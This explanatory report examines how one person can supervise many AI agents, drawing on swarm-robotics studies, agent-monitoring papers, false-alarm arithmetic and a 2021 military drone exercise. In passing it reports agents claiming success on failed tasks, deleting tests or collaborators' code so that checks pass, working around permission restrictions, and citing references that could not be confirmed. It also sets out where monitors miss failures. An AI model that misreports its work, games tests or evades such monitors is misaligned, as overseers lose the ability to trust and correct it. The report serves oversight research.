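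Grouping agents by kind of task helps when the tasks differ in size or importance. If 90 agents have finished tidying small files and 10 are 5% of the way through moving a customer database, average progress is 90.5%. With a separate row for each kind of task, the supervisor would see that the database work has barely begun.

Grouping works only when there are far fewer groups than agents. If 100 agents have unrelated tasks, grouping them by task gives 100 rows. Counts by state still work, because an agent waiting for an answer needs the same thing from the supervisor whatever its task. An average is useful when the agents are alike, but a count only requires that the category mean the same thing for each agent.

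However, an agent that keeps trying the same failed repair would normally count as working. Someone has to read the transcript, or have a model read it, to find out that the agent is repeating itself.

### Summaries written by a model

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a tool for reading the transcripts of long agent runs. On a single timeline, it shows data taken directly from the records, such as the number of tokens used or when a sub-agent started, and labels that a language model gives to each stretch of work.

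In their example, an agent tried to produce a machine-learning research paper. It launched sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens. At five tokens a second, a person would need about 700 hours to read that much. The timeline showed that the agent spent a long opening stretch mostly dealing with permissions and other set-up problems, and that drafting and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens. A reviewer could learn a good deal about the run from the timeline without reading much of the text.

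The labels are less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted each of the main agent's 580 outputs into one of ten research activities or "Other", and did so five times. It gave the same label all five times for 81.7% of the outputs, but a model can repeat the same mistake. The agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the agent and the labeller may share blind spots. Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels for comparison, so the labels' accuracy is unknown. A person could start by checking the roughly one hundred outputs whose labels varied.

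Only 2 of the 580 outputs received the label "Hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the method may have missed them. Each output could have only one label, so a hypothesis in the middle of a debugging step would probably have been labelled "Debugging". Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

Checking what a summary includes is much easier than checking what it leaves out. A reviewer can confirm the two "Hypothesising" labels by reading two outputs and some context, since each label links to its place in the transcript. Confirming that there were no other hypotheses would mean reading the remaining 578 outputs.

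The tool labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. That difference may be what matters to a supervisor. A written summary can also leave unclear what an agent did. "Resolved a permissions problem" could describe an agent that asked for access and received it, or one that found a way around the restriction.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that tools of this kind risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Links to the source reduce that risk. They also let a reviewer inspect an individual agent when needed, much as Divband Soorati and colleagues recommend for drones. A count is likewise more useful if it links to the items counted. In the example run, an automatic search of reference databases could not confirm 18 of the 46 works that the agent's paper cited. A failed match does not prove that the agent invented the reference,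 but the reviewer has 18 specific references to check.

Transect starts from the transcript of a completed run, so it suits reviewing work afterwards rather than intervening while agents are running. Pilditch and colleagues also mention Docent, which uses models to help people explore patterns of behaviour across many transcripts. Other products, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, record agents' actions so that developers can inspect and monitor them.

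When there are very many transcripts, even their summaries are too much to read, so in hierarchical summarisation a model summarises each transcript and then summarises the summaries. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic uses this method to look for misuse of models that can operate a computer. They call it early research with room to improve.

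The second round of summarising makes omissions more likely. If each round keeps a given detail nine times out of ten, two rounds keep it about eight times out of ten. The loss is probably greater for rare events. A model that has to describe 100 summaries in a paragraph will tend to report what many of them have in common, and may leave out the one agent that deleted a database. Instructions to the model can help, for example by asking for every irreversible action as well as the general pattern. Activity records are safer where they exist, because a program can search them and list every deletion, whether or not it seems important.

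### Maps of similar transcripts

Transcripts can also appear as dots on a map, with similar ones close together. A model turns each transcript into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content have similar lists. Another program then reduces each list to two coordinates. The map resembles a swarm display, with clusters and stray dots, but the agents have no physical positions.

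Reducing the transcripts to two dimensions distorts some of the distances on the map. Suppose four agents have unrelated tasks and their transcripts are all equally different. Four dots on a flat screen cannot all be the same distance apart. The best arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. With 100 equally different transcripts, some pair must appear more than nine times as far apart as another. A supervisor may therefore see clusters and outliers where there are none.

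The distances in the original lists avoid this problem, but they reflect what the embedding captures, which is often the subject of the text. Two agents working on the same bug may produce very similar transcripts, even if one fixes it and the other deletes the test that revealed it. Two agents waiting for the same password may be far apart because one is writing a report and the other is testing a website. Unlike the distance between two robots, the distance between two dots doesn't show whether the agents can affect each other or need the same help.

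A map can still help a supervisor decide what to read. With time for ten transcripts, they might read one from each of ten clusters instead of ten at random. If they find a serious mistake, they might read the nearest transcripts next, since agents with similar work may have made it too. Two dots in almost the same place may mean that two agents are doing the same job. Embedding a short description of each agent's current problem, instead of the whole transcript, would probably also help, because agents with similar problems would end up close together. But the map would then miss anything the descriptions left out.

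For agents that share work, a map of files may be more useful than a map of text. Pilditch and colleagues traced which agents had opened files that others had written. They found 922 such cases across 131 sessions, two thirds of them in the folder that held the manuscript. If a draft contains an error, a supervisor can use these links to list the agents that opened it afterwards and check their work. The links don't show whether an agent used what it read, and Pilditch and colleagues could not determine the purpose of 558 of the 922 cases. Their records also missed direct messages between agents, so an error passed on that way would not appear on the map.

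## Finding the member that has gone wrong: the vanishing-drone studies

A group's centre and spread can hide a single broken robot, so an operator has to look at individual robots to find it. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of individual robots, and how hard they find it, when the size of the swarm keeps changing.

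Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared. The viewer then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. Guessing would give the right colour about a quarter of the time.

In the first study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw between 8 and 24 drones, and the number could change by as much as 16.

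### Small and large changes in group size

Small changes in the number of drones barely affected accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people generally rated their workload as equal or lower after two drones were added, and equal or higher after two were removed. Ten drones therefore tended to feel harder to watch after twelve than after eight. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases let people adjust gradually, while the effort of watching a larger swarm lingers after a small decrease.

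When the number of drones changed by eight, these differences in workload disappeared, but people were now less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues think that a large change shocks viewers into starting afresh.

A simpler explanation is that people are slow to change their ratings. Someone who has just given twelve drones a 5 may also give ten drones a 5, because the clips look much alike, and reconsider only when the number obviously changes. Ratings alone can't distinguish this from lingering effort. Hunt and colleagues had also predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, but the ratings moved less after larger jumps. The samples were small and the paper reports no significance tests, so the accuracy result justifies only some caution just after a script has launched thirty new agents.

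Hunt and colleagues did not intend the clips to model real drone failures. Software could often flag those automatically, because a drone that vanishes also stops sending signals. A computer can likewise detect when a software agent crashes. A machine that keeps running but does the wrong thing is harder to detect.

People struggle with that case even in a swarm. *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes a simulated drone swarm that one failed member pulled off course. In one scenario, 51% of participants picked out the local group containing the failed drone, but only 11% directly identified the drone.

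### Why a faulty robot stands out

Outlier detection means finding the member of a group that behaves differently from its peers or from its own past. Peers are a good standard in a swarm because every robot follows the same rules. If nineteen robots are moving together and one is turning in circles, an observer can see which one to check without a description of correct flocking.

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, had robots make this comparison themselves. Each of 20 simulated robots recorded six yes-or-no facts about each neighbour, such as whether it was moving and whether it had another robot within 15 centimetres. Software modelled on the immune system treated common combinations of these facts as normal and rare ones as abnormal, and the robots then voted on whether a neighbour was abnormal.

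One robot in the swarm had one of seven faults. When all the robots were doing the same thing, the swarm identified the faulty one 89% of the time on average for five of the faults, including dead motors, but only 55% and 32% of the time for the other two. In tests without a fault, the swarm correctly treated its members as normal 97% to 99% of the time. Nobody had to define normal behaviour in advance, so what counted as normal changed with what the group was doing. When the robots switched behaviours, false alarms stayed at 1% or less.

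Most of the faults the method missed didn't change the robot's visible behaviour. For example, a broken sensor goes unnoticed if the current task doesn't use it. The method also flagged a few healthy robots whose behaviour was unusual because they were slow to join a flock.

A robot's peers can still serve as a standard for detecting faults when the robots do somewhat different things. In a foraging task, some robots explored while others signalled, collected or carried resources home, and the swarm identified the faulty robot 84% of the time for six of the seven faults. But all 20 robots ran the same controller and took turns at the same few roles, and a fact such as "is moving" meant the same thing for each robot.

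### When every agent has its own task

One agent might be fixing a bug while another translates a manual and a third removes old customer records. Only the third deletes data, so comparing it with its peers would flag it for doing its job. If the first agent edited a test to hide the bug, the comparison would miss it, because the translator edits files too. With 100 agents on unrelated tasks, nearly every agent's behaviour is rare, so a rule that flags rare behaviour would flag almost all of them.

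Some behaviour, such as repeating a command that keeps failing, is suspicious in any task. A supervisor can write rules to catch it, but those rules come from the supervisor's knowledge rather than from the group. To judge other behaviour, the supervisor needs something else to compare the agent with.

### Other agents on the same task

One way to restore the peer baseline is to give several agents the same task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models each answer 200 questions ten times, using tools to search for and read documents. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, its answers were right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, they were right 41% to 65% of the time. Part of this gap arose because models behave more consistently on easy questions.

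For three of the four models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed gave 87% to 88% accuracy, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. The models then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions, and a person would have to deal with the rest. Agreement also can't reveal an error that every run repeats. Checking 200 tasks with this method takes 600 runs.

Past successful runs can also serve as peers. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) examined tasks that the same model sometimes completed and sometimes failed. Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families, and found that failed runs strayed further from this list. Lee estimated that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

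That restart would come three quarters of the way through, because successful and failed runs looked alike on this measure for at least the first half. An agent may make its decisive mistake much earlier, but a list of tools doesn't show whether it used the right tool on the wrong file. This comparison also can't be made for a one-off task, which has no earlier successes.

### The agent's own past

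A monitor can also compare an agent with its own successful runs on other tasks. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent that operated a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks. In 64 of those failures it ended by claiming success, so asking it how things had gone would have been little help.

Their monitor scores each step by combining six signals, including how much the agent writes, how often it uses phrases such as "going in circles" and how unexpectedly the screen changes. The score is high when the step looks unlike those in successful runs. The monitor subtracts 0.5 from each score and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The total therefore soon falls back after one odd step but builds up over a long struggle. If every step scores 1.5, the total rises by 1 each time and passes the alarm threshold of about 17 at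 the seventeenth step.

At that threshold, the monitor caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. A lower threshold caught 60.6% of failures but raised the false-alarm rate to 15.9%. The 361 tasks covered ten kinds of application, and struggling agents apparently look similar in many of them, which is encouraging for a supervisor whose agents have different tasks.

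However, the monitor misses failures that involve no struggle. At the stricter threshold, it caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications but none in document or media-player tasks, where the agent often finished quickly but wrongly. The baseline is also specific to the system it was built from. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger model for planning, the false-alarm rate tripled, so a team that upgrades its agents would have to collect new successful runs and set the threshold again.

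### A test of the result

A test compares the result with what the task required, so it needs no information about normal behaviour. It can catch failures that don't show in the agent's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the agent carried out its plan smoothly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content, the same agent scored 0.99. The benchmark's automatic check distinguished the two runs, which the monitor could not do.

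Someone has to write the test, though. One test can cover 100 file conversions, but 100 unrelated tasks may need 100 tests. A test also checks only what its writer thought of, which is why the coding agent that deleted a collaborator's feature still passed every original test. And a test run at the end of a task comes too late if the agent has already sent the wrong refund.

### Another model as supervisor

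A second model can read an agent's work and judge each action against the task the agent was given. The agents don't need to have similar tasks, and the check can happen before any harm is done. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a supervising model has the same reliability problems as the agents it supervises.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how much such supervisors help. Worker agents handled refunds, recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could allow the action or replace it. The supervisor could step in only once per run and did not know how the run would end. Of the 87 recorded runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

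To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment it occurred and let the worker continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after the worker's own. They then compared the success rates. The net score averages this difference over all 87 runs, with 5 points off for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Net damage prevented, in points | Gain on failing runs, in points | False alarms on 25 succeeding runs |
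|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so their results differed mainly because of how they intervened. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 but gained the least. It often made the worker read another document early in the run, and the worker could then still make the same mistake. When the model saw the whole run afterwards and knew that the run had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points. A model that explains failures well may therefore be a poor choice for preventing them.

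Canale and Soulis warn that a supervisor could score well by recognising a weak worker's style instead of its error. Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest worker, produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failed ones. A supervisor that distrusted all the other workers would therefore have seemed good at spotting errors.

They tested this by adding six more successful runs from the weaker workers. A supervisor relying on style should have raised more false alarms on those workers' successes than on Qwen's. Instead, the false alarm rate was 8% for the weaker workers and 18% for Qwen. This is fairly good evidence against the worry, although a full test would need equal numbers of successes and failures from each worker.

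The mix of runs is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. In this test, 71% of the runs were failing, and Canale and Soulis had selected failures that the worker tended to repeat. A supervisor that treats every run as suspect does well here.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 200 agents are running and 2% of them, or four, are failing. A monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy agents. On average, it raises 3.6 true alarms and, from the 196 healthy agents, 9.8 false ones, so about one in four alarms is real.

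More generally, let *p* be the share of agents that are failing, *d* the share of failures the monitor catches, and *f* the share of healthy agents it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to 200 agents.

| Agents failing | Failures caught | Healthy agents flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
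|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| 2% | 42.3% | 6.6% | 1.7 | 12.9 | 12% |

The last row uses the rates that Kumar and colleagues measured at their stricter threshold. About 20% of their agent's runs failed, so most of the alarms in their experiment were real. With the same monitor and a much better agent, most alarms would be false. As agents improve, an alarm becomes less likely to be real unless the monitor improves too.

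The supervisors in the simulated shop show the same effect. GPT-6 Luna stepped in on all 62 failing runs and 8 of the 25 succeeding ones, so 89% of its interventions were on failing runs. If it oversaw 200 agents at those rates and four were failing, it would flag all four along with about 63 healthy agents, and only 6% of its alarms would be real. Twenty-five runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely, but the share of real alarms would still drop by a large amount.

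Setting a monitor to raise fewer false alarms also makes it miss more failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that caught only 11.3% of failures when set to raise no false alarms on its test runs.

A low false-alarm rate can also mislead if it applies to each action instead of each agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by coding agents. If 200 agents take 100 such actions each, that rate produces about 80 false alarms.

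### What the alarms ask of a person

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the 13.4 alarms in the example take about two and a quarter hours, including more than an hour and a half spent on healthy agents. The person has to investigate each alarm as if it were real, even though they expect it to be false.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the share of warnings that were real while participants were busy with another task. Participants answered quickly when most warnings were real and mostly slowly when few were. Their strategies were close to the best possible for the experiment's rewards and penalties, so slow answers need not come from carelessness. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same pattern as the "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which frequent false alarms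 reduce trust and people respond later or less often.

Anthropic found something similar with requests for permission, which are also mostly harmless. It had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code, but the decline in refusals over a session fits the older research.

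A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach anyone. Anthropic's system first applies a quick filter, which wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower check then reviews only the flagged actions and reduces that rate to 0.4%. However, it also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on just 52 real cases.

The agent can also deal with an alarm itself. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, and the system turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This interrupts the person less often, but the agent still spends time on each alarm. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents with a supervisor that raised false alarms, and found that responding to them took up to 31% of GPT-6 Astra's model calls.

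The way an alarm is presented may affect how much thought it gets from the person it reaches. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but a plan gives the person something to judge. An alarm that shows the task, the suspicious action and the reason for concern would probably get more thought than one that only names an agent.

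Agents that raise no alarm need some attention too. In the example, about 187 agents stay silent, and on average 0.4 of them are failing. Someone who reviews 20 of the silent agents at random has only about a 4% chance of finding a failing one, so spot checks are a slow way to learn how much the monitor misses. Planting known errors is quicker, and it can test both the monitor and the person who answers its alarms.

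## One commander and more than 100 robots: the 2021 field exercise

Every alarm, question and check takes some of the supervisor's time. Fan-out, the estimate of how many machines one person can manage, compares the neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can work acceptably by itself, with the interaction time (IT), which is how long one visit from the operator takes:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

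Suppose a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and a visit takes 1 minute. After visiting one robot, the operator can visit nine others before the first needs help again, so the fan-out is 10.

The formula comes from Brigham Young University in the early 2000s. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up, IT / (NT + IT). Fan-out is one divided by this share, which is a tenth in the example. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, measured how quickly the performance of simulated robots fell when 32 students turned to something else. A robot under joystick control stopped within about half a second, so its fan-out was barely above one. Robots that followed a list of waypoints kept going for longer. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction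 Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, applied neglect tolerance to teams of several robots.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with races in simulated mazes. Eight people each searched for ten targets with 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number of robots moving. People kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a short way ahead. In mazes with fewer obstacles, they kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. Fan-out therefore depends on the robot and the task as well as the person.

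Each visit to a robot also takes more effort when there are more robots. When Olsen and Wood ran one type of robot at a fifth of its top speed, it took longer to get stuck, and fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4. But the effort per visit rose by about 40%. They think the extra effort went into choosing which robot to visit and recalling what it was doing. The larger number of robots also achieved less, since 4.4 slow robots cover little more than half as much ground per minute as 1.6 fast ones.

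### Machines that have to wait

In the example, ten robots would keep the operator busy every minute, and only if they needed help at evenly spaced times. In practice, two robots may need help at once, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

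An average wait of 1 minute reduces the fan-out in the example from 10 to 5.5. The wait depends on the number of robots. The table below assumes that the example's 9 minutes and 1 minute are averages, that the actual times vary randomly (with exponential distributions), and that the operator helps robots in the order they need it.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait, in minutes | Corrected fan-out |
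|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 56% | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The corrected formula still allows six robots when the operator has six, but only 5.6 when the operator has seven. Random timing alone therefore lowers the maximum from ten robots to six, even though an operator with six is free almost half the time.

A robot also waits when nobody notices that it needs help, and in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment this caused more waiting than queues did. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones, using one of four displays that gave different amounts of automated help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including all the waiting lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

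One display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. Its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and missed drones that needed help at that moment. Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough, but a supervisor of software agents could easily make the same mistake with a planning tool.

The correction counts the time a machine spends waiting as time the operator spent on it, though the operator may have been helping another machine. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) later found that vehicles waited longer when operators were busier, so using a single fixed waiting time is also a simplification.

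Designers still use fan-out for a first estimate. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to choose test fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. Each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, so a fleet of 15 would need the pilot about every 18 seconds. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning simple handling tasks would occupy one operator for 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages don't limit how many robots might call for help at once.

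### The exercise at Fort Campbell

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, aimed for far more. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the commanders of one of the two teams that took part.

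The team's swarm mixed small ground rovers with several kinds of quadcopter, which cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The robots searched the town for printed codes that represented things like hostile people, explosives and clues to the location of an important target. Some of these objects could disable a robot by radio. By the standards of the first survey of human-swarm interaction, the group was closer to a multi-robot team than to a swarm, because the robots had explicit tasks and different abilities.

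The commander worked in a closed room, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The display grouped robots that shared a task and gave each group its own colour. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment and current task. A panel on one side listed the tasks in progress. Another on the opposite side listed hazards and other finds, and showed which threats still needed attention.

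Before each mission, the team wrote a plan and tested it in simulation. The plan divided the mission into phases, and the commander started each phase, or part of it, with a virtual button. The commander could also issue a tactic, a ready-made group command such as "surveil this building". A program called the dispatcher then chose robots that had the right equipment and were near the target, and turned the tactic into instructions for each robot.

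The robots planned their own routes and avoided obstacles. When a drone's battery ran low, it could call for a replacement and fly back. Disabled drones returned to the launch area by themselves. If the swarm had already found a "medic" that could revive disabled rovers, they drove to it.

One person could far exceed a fan-out of ten by commanding robots in groups. If a visit takes 1 minute and sets a group to work for 9 minutes, the formula still gives ten, but that now means ten groups, or 100 robots if each group has ten. On 16 November, for example, the opening plan contained eight tactics, and the commander launched 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes.

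The "100 robots" in the title include virtual ones, which took the same commands as real robots but were marked as virtual on the display. In the main shifts with one commander and workload data, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots available. On 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the team added 30 virtual ones. On 17 November, more than 100 robots had tasks at the same time, but all of them were virtual. Virtual robots make less work for a commander because they can't block each other. The largest swarm, with 140 physical and 50 virtual robots, had two commanders.

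### Estimating the commander's workload

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks used these data to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so visual workload came from an existing model of a person supervising one large drone. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined the five estimates into a score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload.

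Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, which matches 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates. The data cover about 17 hours, including about 31 minutes of overload in total.

Their abstract nevertheless says the commander's workload frequently crossed the overload threshold. Both statements can be true because most episodes were short. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest unbroken episode lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Adams says in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that overload happened "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time".

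Some periods were much harder than average. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. The overall percentage is an average over 17 hours that include long waits for repairs, so it is a poor guide to such periods, which may be when supervision matters most.

### What set off the overload

The number of robots was a poor guide to overload. The table shows four shifts with the same commander.

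| Shift | Robots available | Estimates in the overload range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 virtual | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
| 13 November, 14:30 | 74 physical, 20 virtual | 2.2% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | About 90 physical, plus virtual ones | 0.5% |

The shift with the fewest robots in this table had the highest share of overload in the whole exercise. Adams and colleagues don't explain why, and the speech data for that day are missing. They do describe what made the work hard on other shifts.

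Choosing robots one by one was a major cause of the commanders' high workload. The dispatcher assigned real and virtual robots alike, so when only virtual ones were supposed to fly, the commander had to select them individually. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. Both commanders said this task added to their workload. One reported feeling "red lined" when it went on for long, and one called it tedious and prone to error. In effect, the commander's effort again depended on the number of robots, O(n), rather than the number of groups, O(k).

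Launching many robots at once also made work for the commander, because the robots blocked each other over the launch area. They tried to clear these jams themselves, and the commander normally gave them time. On 16 November, with the visitors watching, the commander stepped in early with new tactics and became overloaded within the first five minutes. This resembles the swarm research on waiting before giving a new command, although nobody measured whether the jams would have cleared sooner without help.

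The longest episode of overload, on 17 November, came as the commander tried to issue tactics while the system kept malfunctioning. The radio network kept failing, and the team had restarted the system with 30 virtual robots, so the overload had little to do with directing a large swarm. Later in the same shift, some drones fell from the sky in strong wind while the display wasn't updating, and colleagues pressed the commander to bring the rest back. The other commander used the phrase "flying blind" for working with positions that were half a minute or more out of date.

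Starting a prepared plan, in contrast, hardly changed the workload because the commander only had to press a button, as Adams explains in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* But one of the commanders pointed out that the interface offered no real way to change the plan once new information came in. The commander had to respond with separate tactics, and preparing those did raise the workload.

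### How strong the evidence is

Only two people served as commander. Both had helped to develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The exercise shows that people with this much practice can do the job, but not how well a newly trained operator would.

The algorithm's workload scores have errors, possibly in both directions. It probably overestimated physical workload on the most stressful days, because stress raises heart rate and breathing rate. It may have underestimated visual workload, because following dozens of robots in a headset is unlike watching one large drone. The commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did.

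A moderate workload also doesn't prove that someone is supervising well. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators were often inactive while a drone needed help because they didn't know about the problem. Such an operator would probably have a comfortable workload score. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but a stronger test would also count the problems they missed and measure how long robots waited for help.

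The commander also had help. Other people set up the dispatcher, watched for danger in the field, changed batteries and walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones. A colleague often told the commander which plan or tactic to issue. "One human" therefore means one person gave the swarm its commands, while others shared the decisions and much of the upkeep.

The second team, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, describes this division of labour more explicitly. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 robots at the same exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But they also describe five human roles, which they defined by finding how much responsibility one person could handle without overload.

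| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets the objectives and changes the plan, but does not command the robots directly |
| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into tactics and reports what the swarm finds |
| Swarm health engineer | Watches the network and the state of each robot, and fixes faults remotely |
| Field operations officer | Organises launch, recovery, maintenance and safety |
| Field support staff | Deploy and recover the robots |

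Adams and colleagues' swarm commander did roughly the same work as this team's swarm operator. If one person filled each of the first three roles, there were 58 robots for each person at the controls. That is still a large number, but the operator could concentrate on the group partly because the health engineer looked after individual robots.

Software agents need no battery changes, so the two field roles mostly disappear, but the other three remain. Someone who runs 100 agents alone has to decide what they should achieve, instruct them and find out why particular ones failed. A small team could divide this work in the same way, with one person directing the batch and another investigating the agents that have problems.

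### How many machines the task needs

The best number of machines also depends on the work. *Determining Effective Swarm Sizes for Multi-Job Type Missions* (Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) studies missions in which a swarm searches an area and must deal immediately with the jobs it finds. Each type of job needs a different number of vehicles for a different length of time. The paper compares swarm sizes using a queueing model in which jobs cannot wait for a vehicle to become free.

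A simplified version shows how much the length of the task matters. Suppose a job turns up once a minute on average and occupies one vehicle for 5 minutes. Ten vehicles would miss about 2% of the jobs. If each job took 10 minutes, they would miss about 21%.

This calculation gives the number of vehicles the mission needs, which may be more or fewer than one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich make the related point that some tasks, such as a search with only two targets, don't benefit from more robots. Likewise, a supervisor who could manage 30 software agents gains nothing from using more than ten if the job divides into only ten useful pieces.

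### Which conditions software agents meet

Three features of the exercise did most to make the large number possible, and software agents have them to different degrees.

The first was a small set of commands. The commander chose tactics from a menu, and the team had already tested them in simulation and in earlier exercises. People usually instruct software agents in free text, so each new instruction is untested. A team that often repeats a job, such as converting files or updating a library, could write one instruction, test it on a few cases and reuse it. Nobody can prepare a menu like this for a set of unrelated tasks.

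Automatic assignment is easier with software agents than with robots. Agents that run on the same model are largely interchangeable until they receive a task, and differ mainly in the tools and data they can use. A lead agent or an ordinary program can do the dispatcher's job. But just as the dispatcher mixed up real and virtual robots, a scheduler could give an agent access to a live customer database instead of a test copy. If the supervisor then has to check every assignment by hand, automatic assignment loses most of its benefit.

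The third feature was software that kept the robots apart. Plans sent groups to separate regions, and the robots chose routes around obstacles and each other, although the jams show that this did not always work. Separate copies of the code keep coding agents apart in a similar way, but two changes that work on their own may fail together. A supervisor can see a jam of drones on the display immediately, but may not discover a conflict between code changes until someone combines them.

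The exercise also made results unusually easy to check. When a robot read a printed code, the system looked it up and put the matching symbol on the map. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more errors and might increase the commander's workload. Software agents' results are rarely this easy to check, so reviewing them can take up most of a visit.

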